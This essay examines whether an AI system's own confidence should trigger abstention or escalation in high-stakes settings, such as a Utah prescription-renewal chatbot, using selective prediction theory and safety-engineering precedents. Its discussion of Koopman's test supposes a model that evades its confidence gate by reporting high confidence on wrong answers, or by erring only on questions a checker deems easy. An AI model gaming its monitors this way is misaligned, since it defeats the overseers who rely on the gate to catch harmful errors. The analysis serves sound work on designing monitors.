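# Should an AI system's own confidence decide when it abstains? Independent confidence sources in high-stakes decisions

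## Abstention, escalation and the confidence scores that trigger them

An AI system that answers questions or acts for people will sometimes be wrong, so its operators have to decide in advance how to handle doubtful cases. The system can abstain, declining to answer or act, or it can escalate, passing the case to a person or a stronger system, which takes extra resources. Many designs settle the choice with a gate, a rule that lets the system proceed only when a confidence score meets a threshold. Researchers call this selective prediction, and the idea is decades older than language models. The dispute is over whether the confidence source, meaning whatever produces the score, should be the model whose answer is in question or something else.

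Since January 2026, Utah has let a company called Doctronic use a chatbot to renew medicines that a licensed clinician previously prescribed. The chatbot asks about the patient's history and checks a national pharmacy database. The system then either renews the prescription and sends it to a local pharmacy or transfers the patient to a doctor, according to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In the state's five-month results, reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. They called 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

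Out of 1,000 requests, then, about 65 were renewals that a doctor would have held back and about 87 were escalations that a doctor thought needless. Every gate makes both kinds of mistake, and for a given score, moving the threshold only trades one against the other. (The 65 may be too low. The doctors judged from the information the chatbot had gathered, so a question it failed to ask would not show up.)

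Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a plan in which doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. From then on, the system works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. The escalations so far followed from features of the case, such as a need for new lab work. Written rules like these handle the problems that people foresaw. To catch other problems, an operator would want a confidence score. Once the system works alone, doctors see only the cases it escalates, so it matters a good deal whether that score comes from the system itself or from an independent source.

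### The threshold rule

The rule for setting the threshold, which engineers now call Chow's rule, comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. He returned to the problem in 1970, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) credits the cost-based model to that later paper.

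Take a system that works out a drug dose and can either send it to the ward or pass it to a pharmacist. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs L, and the pharmacist's check costs d. Let p be the probability that the answer is right. Sending it costs (1 − p) × L on average, and passing it on costs d whatever the answer. Sending is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × L < d, which is the same as p > 1 − d/L.

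If a wrong answer has a loss of L = 100 and a check has a loss of d = 5, the threshold is 0.95. Sending an answer with a probability p = 0.90 of being correct has an expected loss of 10, twice the loss from checking it. Sending one with p = 0.99 has an expected loss of 1, so checking it would add 4.

If right answers also carry a cost, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the limit on the probability of error as (cost of rejecting − cost of being right) / (cost of an error − cost of being right). When the cost of being right is zero, this is d/L again. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule in terms of gains. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so the best policy is to answer exactly when p is at least t. At t = 0.95 the loss is 19. Choosing that threshold means accepting that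 one wrong dose cancels out nineteen right ones, and it may be easier to ask a hospital committee about that trade-off than about a probability.

The costs can change from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a rejection cost that depends on the input, so the threshold drops when the pharmacist is busy and rises when she is idle. The pharmacist also makes mistakes, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the literature on learning to defer includes the expert's error rate in the calculation. If a fraction e of the escalated cases still ends in a wrong dose, escalation costs d + eL and the threshold falls to 1 − d/L − e. With e at 2%, it falls from 0.95 to 0.93. The relevant e is her error rate on the cases the gate sends her, which are likely to be the hard ones, so her overall error rate may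 underestimate it.

In plain abstention, no pharmacist takes over the question, so d is whatever the patient loses by going without an answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. This includes refusals unrelated to p, made because the question has no answer or because answering would do harm. Those refusals need tests other than a confidence threshold.

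So far we have assumed that p is known, but in practice nobody knows it. Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are exact, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that with errors in the estimated probabilities, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that the rule needs only the side of the threshold on which p falls. If the threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. A score can therefore be inaccurate over most of its range and still work well for deciding when to abstain, as long as it is accurate near the threshold.

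The probability p must also refer to the right event. The gate needs the probability of the event that causes the loss L. For a system that looks up a patient's record, computes a dose and writes the order, that event is a wrong order reaching the ward. Scores for the individual steps do not determine this probability. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two steps that depend on the same fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, the whole task succeeds half the time. If the second step succeeds on tails instead, the task never succeeds. In both cases 0.5 is the correct score for each step, and multiplying the scores gives 0.25, which is wrong for the whole task.

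### Calibration and discrimination

An operator who cannot observe p uses a score s instead. How well this works depends on the calibration and discrimination of s. A score is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the answers are right, so that nine in ten answers scored 0.9 are right. It discriminates well if it ranks right answers above wrong ones. A score can be well calibrated without discriminating. If a model is right on 85% of questions and gives every answer a score of 0.85, its calibration is perfect, but Lin and colleagues note that a constant score like this carries no information about which answers are wrong.

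Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. It sorts answers into bins by confidence score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 0.98 adds about 0.96 to the sum, while a correct one adds almost nothing. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a bad value alone does not show which of them is poor.

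AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random ranking gives 0.5. The risk–coverage curve comes closest to showing how a confidence threshold performs in use. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, define coverage as the share of cases the system answers and selective risk as the error rate among those. Lowering the threshold step by step traces selective risk against coverage. The area under the curve (AURC) averages the selective risk, so lower is better.

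If five answers, ranked from the highest score to the lowest, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the selective risk is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5 as the gate admits them one at a time. The average of these values, the AURC, is about 0.20. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, five are in the correct order, so AUROC is 0.83. Swapping the third and fourth answers lowers AURC to 0.13 and raises AUROC to 1. Both metrics depend only on the order of the scores, so they would be the same whether the scores ran from 0.99 down to 0.95 or from 0.6 down to 0.1. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy on the selected answers stays the same under any strictly increasing change to the scores.

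The two properties therefore matter differently to someone building a gate. Suppose a model outputs 0.98 on a group of cases where it is right 85% of the time. A gate with a threshold of 0.95 lets them all through, at an average cost of 15 each, when a check would have cost 5. The operator can easily fix this by collecting cases with known outcomes, finding that the model is right 85% of the time when it outputs 0.98, and replacing 0.98 with 0.85. The gate then escalates those cases but still lets through any group where the model outputs 0.999 and is right 97% of the time. Wu and colleagues make this correction with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from raw scores to observed accuracy on held-out data and preserves the ranking.

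If the model outputs 0.98 on every case but is right only 85% of the time, the same recalibration turns every score into 0.85 and the gate escalates everything. No remapping can do better, because every case would still have the same score. For 1,000 cases with 150 wrong answers, sending every answer costs 15,000 and escalating every case costs 5,000. A score that identified exactly the 150 wrong answers would reduce the cost to 750. Recalibration therefore saves 10,000, but saving any of the remaining 4,250 requires a score that discriminates between right and wrong answers.

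*Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), a study of 20 language models, reports that some come close to this extreme. It claims that a threshold on such a model's confidence will lead it to abstain on nothing or at random, and that a model that is 94% accurate with uninformative confidence is more dangerous than one that is 88% accurate with a working signal. The paper argues for the second claim but does not measure it, and at the costs used above, the claim holds only if the working signal is fairly good. Over 1,000 cases, the 94% model makes 60 errors, which cost 6,000 if nobody checks. The 88% model makes 120 errors. If its gate catches 100 of them by escalating 200 cases, the total cost is 3,000, which supports the claim. If the gate catches only 60 with the same 200 escalations, the total is 7,000, and the 88% model does worse.

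Researchers disagree about how much calibration matters. Luo and colleagues argue that it is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction, because a calibrated score can still lead a system to accept wrong answers and reject right ones, while a badly calibrated score can still rank every right answer above every wrong one. Wu and colleagues prove that, across the whole range of thresholds, reporting the true probability is the only policy that maximises expected utility. Both claims are correct, despite the apparent conflict, because they assume different operators. An operator with plenty of labelled cases can adjust the threshold until the error rate is acceptable, without needing calibrated scores. Calibration matters to an operator who computes a threshold of 0.95 from L and d and applies it directly, because a score of 0.95 must then mean a 95% chance of being right. Poor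 discrimination is the more serious defect in a confidence source, since labelled cases can compensate for poor calibration, but poor calibration is serious where labels are scarce.

Two confidence scores can have nearly the same AUROC but different ECEs. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of scoring the answers that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. A score taken from the probability of a "yes" had an AUROC of 0.807 and an ECE of 0.219, while a score that a model wrote out as a percentage had an AUROC of 0.805 and an ECE of 0.160. Someone choosing by ECE would prefer the written percentage, but remapping the scores would remove most of that advantage.

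### What high stakes do to the threshold

The threshold approaches 1 as the loss from an error grows. With d still at 5, L = 1,000 gives 0.995 and L = 10,000 gives 0.9995. At these thresholds, the gate has to separate answers that are right 99% of the time from answers that are right 99.95% of the time. Overconfident scores, which Wu and colleagues found even in frontier models, cluster in this range for both correct and incorrect answers. A model that reports its confidence in whole percentages cannot express 0.9995.

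The usual measures are of little help here because they average over all answers. With ten equal-width bins, all scores from 0.9 to 1.0 fall into one. Half the answers in that bin might score 0.92 and be right 97% of the time, while the other half score 0.998 and are right 94.8% of the time. The average score and average accuracy would both be 0.959, so the bin would add nothing to the expected calibration error (ECE). But a gate at 0.995 would let through only the less accurate half.

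Wu and colleagues designed the Behavioral Alignment Score to expose rare, very confident errors. A right answer with confidence s earns s, and a wrong one earns s + ln(1 − s). A wrong answer therefore loses about 0.2 at confidence 0.5, 2.9 at 0.98, and 5.9 at 0.999. Wu and colleagues show that two models with identical ECE or identical AURC can differ widely on this score. The standard version gives equal weight to every threshold between 0 and 1, most of which no hospital would consider, but an operator can weight the range that matters.

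High thresholds are also hard to validate because there are few errors to learn from. If an operator checks n answers above the threshold and finds no mistakes, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that it is below 5% takes about 60 error-free cases, below 0.5% about 600, and below 0.05% about 6,000, all above the threshold and with verified outcomes. A single mistake raises the required number of cases by more than half. In Utah's plan, 250 flawless reviews in a group of medicines would put the error rate under about 1.2%, and all 1,250 would put it under about 0.24%. That may be good enough for a blood-pressure tablet, but it would not support a threshold of 0.9995.

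Formal methods can choose a threshold from limited data. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) starts from a calibration set, which contains cases with known outcomes. For each candidate threshold, it computes the error rate among the accepted answers, puts an upper confidence bound on that rate, and keeps the most permissive threshold whose bound stays within the target. The procedure works with any score. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the risk of a threshold chosen this way as a separate statistical question from the calibration of the score, because when someone tries fifty thresholds on the same data and keeps the best one, its apparent performance is partly due to chance.

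These guarantees apply to the average error rate across accepted answers, whereas Chow's rule applies to each answer separately. Suppose the gate sends 900 easy cases with an error rate of 1% and 100 cases just above the threshold with an error rate of 20%. The average is 2.9%, well within a 5% target. But with L = 100, each of those 100 cases has an expected loss of 20 if sent and only 5 if checked. Only a score that separates the two groups would fix this, so a guarantee on the average does not remove the need for a good confidence source.

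### Where the score can come from

The table lists the main confidence sources in rough order of distance from the model that gives the answer. The score at the top comes from the same computation as the answer, while the score at the bottom comes from a predictor that does not take the answer as input.

| Confidence source | What it reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability the model gave each word fragment as it wrote the answer | A likelihood for that exact wording |
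| P(True) | The question and the finished answer, fed back to the same model with a yes-or-no query about correctness | The probability the model puts on "yes" or "true" |
| Verbalised confidence | The question and usually the answer, with a request to state a confidence | A percentage, or words such as "fairly sure" |
| Agreement between samples | Several answers by the same model to one question | The share of answers that agree |
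| Probe | The model's internal activations | A probability of being right, from a small trained classifier |
| Second model as judge | The question and the answer | A verdict or a score |
| Correctness model | The question and the answer, after training on records of past answers and whether they were right | A probability that this answer is right |
| Assessor | The question alone, before the model answers | A probability that the model will succeed |

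The first four are forms of the model's own confidence, but they differ substantially. Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, but they depend on wording. If a model is asked for the capital of France, it splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", so either answer can score low even when almost all the probability is on Paris. Longer answers also tend to get lower likelihoods because of their length, which Lin and colleagues list as a known confound in comparisons of these scores. Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning deals with the wording problem but requires running the model several times.

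P(True) and verbalised confidence both use a new prompt about whether a response is correct. For P(True), Xiao and colleagues show a model the question and the response, ask it to reply "yes" or "no" to whether the response is correct, and record the probability of "yes". For verbalised confidence, they ask for a "calibrated percent probability" and read the number from the text. Wu and colleagues note that methods relying on internal activations are not feasible for closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude. A hospital that rents such a model cannot train a probe on it, but it can still use verbalised confidence, which needs no access to the model's internals, and the sources in the last three rows of the table: a second model as judge, a correctness model or an assessor.

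A judge can return a verdict instead of a number. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model breaks its answer into parts and defends them, while a verifier looks for weaknesses and returns a verdict of accept, challenge or reject. An operator can then set the threshold only between accept and challenge or between challenge and reject, which is coarse for a target like 0.995.

Correctness models and assessors are trained on records of past performance. Xiao and colleagues use "correctness model" for anything that estimates whether an answer is right, including prompts and probes. The table uses the term only for predictors trained on records of questions, answers and outcomes, which is more useful for deciding whom to trust. Xiao and colleagues train the assessor version without the response, to predict whether a named model will answer correctly. Because an assessor runs before the model answers,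 it can send a hard case straight to the pharmacist without running the model, but it cannot detect a misplaced decimal point in a dose the model later writes.

The probe is only partly independent of the model. Engineers train it separately, and its score does not depend on what the model writes about its own certainty. But all its input comes from inside the model, so if the model has misread the patient's weight as pounds instead of kilograms, the probe's score is based on the same misreading.

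## Independent checking in safety engineering, and what it means for a confidence source

The proposal to take the gate's score from outside the model applies a principle from safety engineering that a function should not be the only check on its own failure. Engineers have worked out how to apply it to chemical plants, spacecraft and self-driving vehicles. Their rules show how separate a checker has to be and how much credit a system's own checks can still be given. Their experiments show that separately built safeguards can fail together.

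### Separate equipment, separate teams and separate authority

In a chemical plant, an ordinary control system keeps pressures, temperatures and levels where the operators want them. A second system, the safety instrumented system, closes a valve or shuts the process down when a reading passes a fixed limit. The international standard for this arrangement is IEC 61511, whose 2003 edition India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety — Safety Instrumented Systems for the Process Industry Sector* (2009). Unless engineers build the control system to the standard, they must keep it separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety system. A note defines independence as adequate when neither a failure of the ordinary functions nor programming access to them can cause a dangerous failure of the safety function. The condition on programming access matters for language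 models because developers update them often. If an update to the model can change the confidence score that the abstention gate reads, the gate does not meet this condition, even if nothing has failed.

Under the standard, designers may count the control system's own protection as one layer of protection, but only with a risk reduction factor below 10, so they cannot assume that it will stop as many as nine in ten dangerous events. One reason for caution, given in another note, is that part of the control system may itself have started the event. To claim a factor above 10, designers have to build the control system to the requirements for a safety system.

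A hospital could apply the same idea to a model that gets 5% of doses wrong. If it capped the assumed risk reduction at a factor of 10, it could assume that a gate based on the model's own confidence reduces wrong orders to a little over 0.5%. If it needed 0.05%, it would have to find the rest of the reduction elsewhere or show that the model's confidence deserves more credit. The limit of 10 is a rule for plants and doesn't apply to language models, but it is a useful precedent for giving self-monitoring some credit, up to a limit that only further evidence can raise.

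Engineers also worry about parts that the two systems share. If one pressure sensor serves both and sticks at a low reading, the control system lets the pressure rise and the safety system does not trip. This is a common cause failure, in which one cause disables two safeguards. IEC 61511 rules out such sharing unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. Under the standard, designers should also look for less visible causes, such as plugging that affects both relief valves and sensors. Older guidance from HSE, the British safety regulator, adds shared power supplies, wiring routes, maintenance procedures and staff.

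In large software projects, the shared part is often a team of people. If the developers misunderstood the problem, their tests will probably repeat the mistake. Independent verification and validation has an outside team check whether the project has built the right system and built it correctly. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) names technical, managerial and financial independence as the three key parameters, and refers to IEEE 1012, the general standard for verification and validation, for further definitions. This means that the checkers form their own understanding of the problem, the developers' managers do not decide what they examine, and the project does not control their budget.

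Managerial and financial independence protect checking from commercial pressure. In a 1993 review of the Space Shuttle's flight software, the National Academies warned that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to reduce verification when they should expand it. NASA says problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station came to light well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. NASA's account comes from a programme describing its own value, and it does not compare similar projects with and without outside checkers. Still, the incentive is easy to see in an AI system. A company that earns a fee for each prescription its chatbot renews loses money on every escalation, so a hospital should be wary of letting that company also supply the confidence score and set its threshold.

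Designers of autonomous vehicles use a pattern called doer/checker. A complex component, the doer, plans the driving, and a simpler component, the checker, blocks unsafe commands. The advantage is that only the checker has to meet the most demanding safety requirements. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, describes on his blog Safe Autonomy (2019) how designers undo this arrangement without noticing. Some rely on the doer to detect its own faults and send a regular "heartbeat" signal while it is healthy. But a timer can keep sending the heartbeat after much of the driving software has crashed. Even a health check that works properly shows only that the doer is operating as designed, and the design may be unsafe.

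This last point applies to a model's own confidence. If a model has learned the wrong dose for a drug and gives it with a confidence of 0.98, the model is working as trained, so a check for internal faults would find none.

Other designers let the doer override the checker, usually because the checker is too cautious. A simple checker might keep a wide margin around obstacles and so stop the car from entering a narrow alley that it could drive through. Koopman argues that instead of letting the planning software override the checker, designers have to accept either a simple checker that blocks some safe actions or a more complex one that is harder to get right. Similarly, when doctors complain about needless escalations, an operator may be tempted to let cases through when the model's confidence is high.

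Koopman suggests testing any such design by assuming that the doer is trying to defeat safety in the worst way possible, with complete knowledge of the design, and asking whether it could succeed. A gate that reads only the model's own confidence fails this test, because the model could report 0.999 confidence in every wrong dose. The test identifies the parts on which safety depends, and using it doesn't require believing that the model is malicious. Koopman concludes that if the doer could defeat safety, engineers must build it to a high standard too, and anyone who argues that the bad outcome is unlikely needs strong evidence. Failing the test therefore leaves the operator with a burden of proof, but it doesn't show whether the model's confidence is reliable.

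### Monitors around machine-learning components

Functional safety engineering deals with equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm, and its standards bodies have begun to cover AI. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers both AI inside safety functions and non-AI safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe. ISO/IEC is also preparing a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with parts on requirements, guidance and examples. The proposal for the guidance part also includes conventional safety functions around an AI system. The examples part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

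Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, draw on IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, to explain that a monitor must be sufficiently independent of the learned component. Engineers have to analyse common cause failures and cascading failures, in which a fault in one part spreads to the other, and then remove the causes. They can then treat the learned component as unrelated to safety, but the monitor must meet the full safety level that would have applied to the component. For a hospital, this means that an independent predictor would have to be good enough for the stakes as well as separate from the model.

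A report for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) comments most directly on confidence scores. They design a monitor for a vehicle sensor that uses machine learning, with separate guards for the environment, the health of the learned model and the behaviour of the system. One method they consider trains a network to output a confidence value c along with its prediction P. Training measures the network's error on the mixture cP + (1 − c)T, where T is the true answer. If the network gives the right class a probability of 0.3 and sets c to 0.2, the mixture gives that class 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.86, which reduces the error. A penalty for low c stops the network from doing this every time, so it learns to lower c mainly where it would otherwise be wrong.

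Bloomfield and colleagues accept that such a score can help detect unfamiliar conditions. But they think confidence computed as part of the prediction is unlikely on its own to provide enough diversity for a monitor, so they call for an additional guard. They also note that c is not a probability, so engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing and find it again after any change to the model. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that this may be impractical for some applications.

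For the additional guard, Bloomfield and colleagues describe a method that slightly changes important features of the input and counts how often the prediction stays the same. Because the method treats the model as a black box, it holds up better when the model is updated. But they would not use it to detect unfamiliar conditions, because several unfamiliar inputs can all produce the same wrong prediction. Agreement between sampled answers from a language model has a similar weakness, since the answers will agree perfectly if the model always gives the same wrong dose. Bloomfield and colleagues avoid machine learning in the guards themselves because a learned guard may be impossible to verify, and they warn about guards that rely on much the same input data as the sensor.

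In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) work out which of a learned system's outputs a safety layer may use. They say that certification standards prohibit unverifiable machine-learning output in the safety layer, and look for conditions under which an exception would do no harm. They model a car as a network of functions through which faults can spread. A learned obstacle detector feeds the planner, and a verified safety layer brakes when the detector misses an obstacle. They prove that the safety layer can also use the lane detector's output without losing its protection against faults in obstacle detection, because neither detector feeds the other.

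The result is different for anything that feeds the obstacle detector. Let f₁ be the probability that a fault in the detector reaches the planner when nothing blocks it, and let f₃ be the probability that a fault in the shared upstream part also corrupts the safety layer. If the safety layer does not use the upstream part, the probability that the fault gets through is zero. If it does, the probability is f₁ × f₃. The guarantee is then lost, but some protection remains unless the shared fault always corrupts the safety layer (f₃ = 1). The proof covers cars with a verified safety layer and assumes that the layer works correctly except for faults it takes in from the learned part. No confidence predictor for a language model comes close to that standard, but the distinction between separate branches and shared upstream parts is useful for judging one.

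### Separately written programs that failed together

All these rules assume that separation makes failures less likely to coincide. Software engineers relied on the same assumption in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program independently and the system takes a majority vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, at least two of them will fail on only about three inputs in a million. Writing several versions used to be expensive, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again now that language models can write programs cheaply.

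Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave the same specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, told them not to discuss the work with each other, and collected 27 programs. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases, which differed between programs so that the test would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a reference program they had tested heavily.

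The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. All 323 failures of one Virginia program happened on inputs where a particular Irvine program also failed, although less than one shared failure would be expected by chance.

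Some of the programmers made the same mistake when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. A program could compute the angle at one of the points and see whether it was 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blamed this on a weak grasp of geometry and found no fault in the specification. About half of the faults they found appeared in two or more programs, and these shared faults were generally more obscure than the others. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may catch individual slips more readily than common misconceptions. If that is also true of AI systems, wrong answers that pass one good check may be unusually likely to pass another.

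Programs can fail together even when their programmers make different mistakes. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and every programmer's code fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but here they fail together on a tenth of a tenth of the hard inputs, or one input in ten thousand. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes the theory behind this, in which varying difficulty is enough to produce dependent failures. A later refinement showed that if different methods make different inputs hard, failures can coincide less often than independence would predict. Bishop found such a case in reactor software, where a fault in one program always produced a wrong 1 and the matching fault in the other always produced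 a wrong 0, so the two could never be wrong together.

Critics of the 1986 experiment, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had never tested independence in their own study, and that a NASA group had tested it on 20 other programs and also rejected it. Bishop questions how typical the interceptor task was. It contains many results that are true if any one of several conditions holds, which masks an error in one condition unless the others are all false. The others are all false on the same inputs in every version, so errors appear together. Bishop thinks the task may be something of a worst case. The tenfold excess is therefore a poor guide to other tasks, but later experiments with little of this masking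 still found that dependent failures limited the benefit.

Knight and Leveson report that voting reduced the average failure rate by a factor of about 17, from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about one in a million. A safety case that assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

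### The joint miss rate

The same reasoning applies to gates. Consider only the cases where the model's answer is wrong. Let m₁ be the share of these that one gate lets through, and m₂ the share that another lets through. If an answer needs the approval of both gates, harm occurs only when both miss, and

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ + Cov(M₁, M₂).

Here M₁ is 1 if the first gate misses a wrong answer and 0 if it catches it, and M₂ is the same for the second gate. The covariance is the average of M₁ × M₂ minus the product of the two averages. Since M₁ × M₂ equals 1 only when both gates miss, its average is the joint miss rate, and rearranging gives the formula. The covariance is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the gates tend to miss the same wrong answers, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

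For the two student programs with 323 shared failures, the second term, covariance, made up nearly all of the joint failure rate. Their individual failure rates were 0.000323 and 0.000936, whose product is about 0.0000003, but they failed together at a rate of 0.000323. That is the highest rate possible, because a joint failure rate can't exceed the smaller of the two individual rates. Adding a second gate therefore can't let more errors through, but it may catch no additional ones, and it will usually send more correct answers to the pharmacist.

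An operator must measure these rates on wrong answers only. Across all answers, two good scores will agree closely because both are high when the model is right, and this agreement does no harm. Even if no wrong answer in the sample passes both gates, the operator needs about 300 wrong answers to conclude with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 1%. For a model that errs on 5% of cases, that means checking about 6,000 answers. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability required of life-critical software.

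### Five senses of independence

People who ask for an independent confidence source may mean a predictor that differs from the model in any of five ways. It may have its own trained weights. It may have its own training objective, such as predicting correctness instead of producing answers that users like. It may use separate information. It may be under separate control, so that nobody can alter the gate by altering the model. Or it may fail on different cases. A source can have some of these properties without the others, as the table shows for five sources whose independence is debatable.

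| Confidence source | Separate weights | Separate objective | Separate information | Separate control over changes | Failure on different cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's activations | Only for the small classifier | Yes | No | No, because a model update changes its input | Possible, but not where the activations contain the error |
| Recalibrated copy of the model's own score | Only for the fitted curve | Only for the fitted curve | No | No | No |
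| Same model reviewing in a fresh context | No | No | Partly | No | Likely for slips, unlikely for false beliefs |
| Second model from the same developer | Yes | Usually not | Partly | No | Unknown until measured |
| Assessor that sees only the question | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, if the operator holds it | Partly, but it cannot detect a slip in the answer |

In Bansal and colleagues' terms, the probe takes its input from upstream of the answer, so a misread patient weight can corrupt both the answer and the probe's score. The probe can still catch errors, since f₃ is probably below 1. For example, the activations may carry signs of conflict that the final answer does not show. But when the developer updates the model, the activations change, and a probe trained on the old ones may give meaningless scores with no visible fault.

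Recalibration is a clearer case. The recalibrated score is not an independent check, because it ranks answers in the same order as the old score, even though the fitted curve has its own parameters and was fitted to data from outside the model. If an operator used both scores as gates, the looser gate would miss every wrong answer that the stricter one missed. The joint miss rate would therefore equal the smaller of the two rates, as it did for the pair of student programs.

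Running the same model again in a fresh context can provide a useful check, even though both runs share the same weights. If the model made an arithmetic slip while working out a dose, a second run that has not read the first calculation may well get it right, but it will probably repeat the error if the model learned a wrong maximum dose in training. An operator can make the check stronger by giving the second run new information, such as the relevant page of a drug reference. This may reduce shared errors more than switching to a different model that relies only on its memory.

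By NASA's criteria, the second model from the same developer lacks managerial and financial independence. It has separate weights, which many people take to mean it is independent, but its training data and methods probably overlap with those of the first, and the same managers decide when both change. A single adjustment to the developer's preference training could shift the confidence of both models in the same direction. How often the two make the same mistakes has to be measured, since even the 1986 programmers, who worked at two universities, produced matching errors.

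The assessor does well on the first four senses. Nothing the model writes can influence the assessor's score, and the operator can keep the assessor unchanged as long as needed. But it also fails Koopman's test, because a doer that knew its scores could answer correctly on the questions marked hard and wrongly on those marked easy, and the gate would let every wrong answer through. Koopman warns about a related design, in which a checker covers only some of the ways things can go wrong and designers trust the doer for the rest. With an assessor, the operator trusts the model not to make mistakes on questions that look easy. Separate control also has a drawback, because an assessor trained on an older version of the model will keep predicting that version's errors.

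The safety principle requires two of these five senses of independence: failure on different cases and separate control over changes. Failure on different cases is the purpose, since the covariance term depends only on this. Separate weights, objectives and information are ways to achieve it, and an operator can judge them by how much they reduce the joint miss rate. None of the three is strictly necessary. IEC 61511 allows the control and safety systems to exchange operating information, and even to share a sensor where an analysis supports it. The student programs showed that the three are not sufficient either.

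Separate control is also necessary because a joint miss rate measured in March describes the model and the gate as they were in March. If the developer can change the model in April, and thus the score, the operator can no longer rely on the measurement. An operator who runs an open model on its own machines can keep both the model and the gate fixed and decide when to test again. Even the model's own confidence is then under separate control in the relevant sense, because no outside party can alter it. An operator who rents a model over the internet may not have that assurance. Having its own assessor or correctness model would at least keep the scoring rule fixed, although a model update could still make that rule inaccurate.

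If there is only one gate, the two safeguards are the model's answer and the gate, and both fail when a wrong answer gets a passing score. The harm rate is then the model's error rate multiplied by the share of wrong answers that the gate passes. This calculation doesn't depend on where the score came from. The safeguards fail on different cases if the gate uses the model's own confidence and that confidence reliably falls when the model is wrong, but they fail together if the gate uses a separately trained predictor that gives wrong answers high scores.

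### The argument for an independent gate

The engineering analogy supports an outside check, but it applies only in part. Redundant hardware works well largely because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that the same conclusion does not immediately follow for software, where failures come from design faults. A learned model is closer to software in this respect, and its faults may also come from training data it shares with the checker.

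The checks used in a plant are also simpler. A safety system compares a pressure with a limit, and engineers can examine the whole mechanism. HSE recommends simple technical solutions over complex ones for this reason. There is no such simple test of whether a paragraph of medical advice is correct, so the independent predictor is usually another learned system with errors of its own. Taken literally, Koopman's test would probably rule out every such predictor, because a sufficiently knowledgeable doer could find wrong answers that the predictor scores highly.

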